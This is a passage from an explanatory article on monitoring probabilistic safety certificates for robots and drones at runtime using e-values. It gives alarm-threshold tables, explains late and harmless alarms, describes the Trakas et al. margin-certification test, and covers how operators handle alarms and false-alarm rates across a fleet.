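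This stop reduced the number of faulty runs in which the arm left the workspace from 83 to 19, out of 180. The researchers chose a threshold that was low at the start of a run, which makes alarms come earlier but weakens the guarantee against false ones. The next table compares this threshold with two others.

| Wealth needed for an alarm | Bound on false alarms per run | Faulty runs that left the workspace |
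|---|---|---|
| Rises from 3.7 to 10 | 27% | 19 of 180 |
| Always 10 | 10% | 40 of 180 |
| Falls from 546 to 10 | 10% | 65 of 180 |

None of the 30 fault-free runs raised an alarm, but at 95% confidence this rules out only false-alarm rates above about 10%. The researchers trained B on 20 fault-free runs per task but did not prove that it was a valid certificate. The bounds in the table apply only if B meets its condition when there is no fault.

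Stopping the arm made it safer but didn't help it finish its task, which it completed in 12 of the 180 faulty runs without the stop and 10 with it. The researchers then used a few more runs to learn how the fault had changed the arm's response, and corrected the policy's commands to match. With this correction, the arm completed 101 runs and left the workspace in one. The correction was linear, which suits faults such as a rotation or a constant push, so other faults could be harder to repair.

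### Late alarms and alarms without harm

In some of the runs where the stop did not prevent an exit, the arm left the workspace after only 35 to 39 steps, less than two seconds at 20 steps per second, before the monitor had collected enough evidence to raise an alarm. When an alarm came before an exit, the median warning was 52 steps, or 2.6 seconds.

A single large shock can come without warning. Suppose a certificate guarantees safety with probability 99.99%, so that V is at least 10,000 on unsafe states, and the drone is at V = 1. An unmodelled gust with probability 1 in 10,000 per step would throw the drone into the unsafe set. The chance of this gust adds about 1 to the expected next value of V, which is enough to break the certificate's condition if the slack is small. But 94% of one-minute flights contain no such gust, and in the others the first evidence is the crash. If the earlier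 scores were mostly negative, the stake would be zero when the gust came, so even the crash might not raise an alarm.

A certificate can fail while the system remains safe, so an alarm is evidence that the proof no longer applies but doesn't mean the system will crash. In one of the tests by Cao, Wu and colleagues, an added disturbance invalidated the certificate and 47% of runs raised an alarm, but none of the million runs left the safe set.

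### When there is no alarm

As with the offline tests, the absence of an alarm doesn't show that a certificate is valid. An engineer who wants evidence of validity needs a test whose null hypothesis is that the certificate is invalid, as in an equivalence test.

*Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, 2026) does this for a controller that keeps a safety margin against model error. The controller starts with a large margin that the engineer already knows to be safe. It moves to a smaller margin only after the software has collected enough evidence that the model error rarely exceeds the smaller one. In an example with an allowed exceedance probability of 10%, the evidence grows by 5% after each step without an exceedance and falls by 45% after each step with one. Passing the threshold of 20 takes 62 steps in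 a row without an exceedance.

Low probabilities require far more data. For an allowed exceedance probability of one in a million, the test needs about three million steps without an exceedance even with the largest permitted stake, which is the same number the rule of three gives. The result shows only that the probability was below the limit at some time during the test, so to use the smaller margin afterwards, Trakas and colleagues also need a bound on how much the risk can increase.

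### Responding to an alarm

An alarm helps only if the system can switch to a safer behavior. A robot arm over a table can lock its joints, but a drone that stops its motors falls, so it has to land. The landing needs its own guarantee under the new conditions, and that guarantee can't be based on the old noise law.

False alarms also add up over a fleet. With δ = 5% per flight, 1,000 flights could produce up to 50 false alarms on average, each interrupting a flight that may have been safe. To keep the chance of any false alarm in 1,000 flights below 5%, the operator can divide δ by 1,000, which raises the threshold from 20 to 20,000. Because wealth grows by multiplication, reaching the higher threshold takes only about 3.3 times as much evidence per flight, but a short flight may still not provide that much.

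Alternatively, the operator can carry the wealth from one flight to the next. The 5% bound then covers all the flights together, and evidence of a small but persistent violation can build up over many flights. But losses also carry over, so a long period without violations can delay the next alarm unless the software keeps some wealth in reserve.
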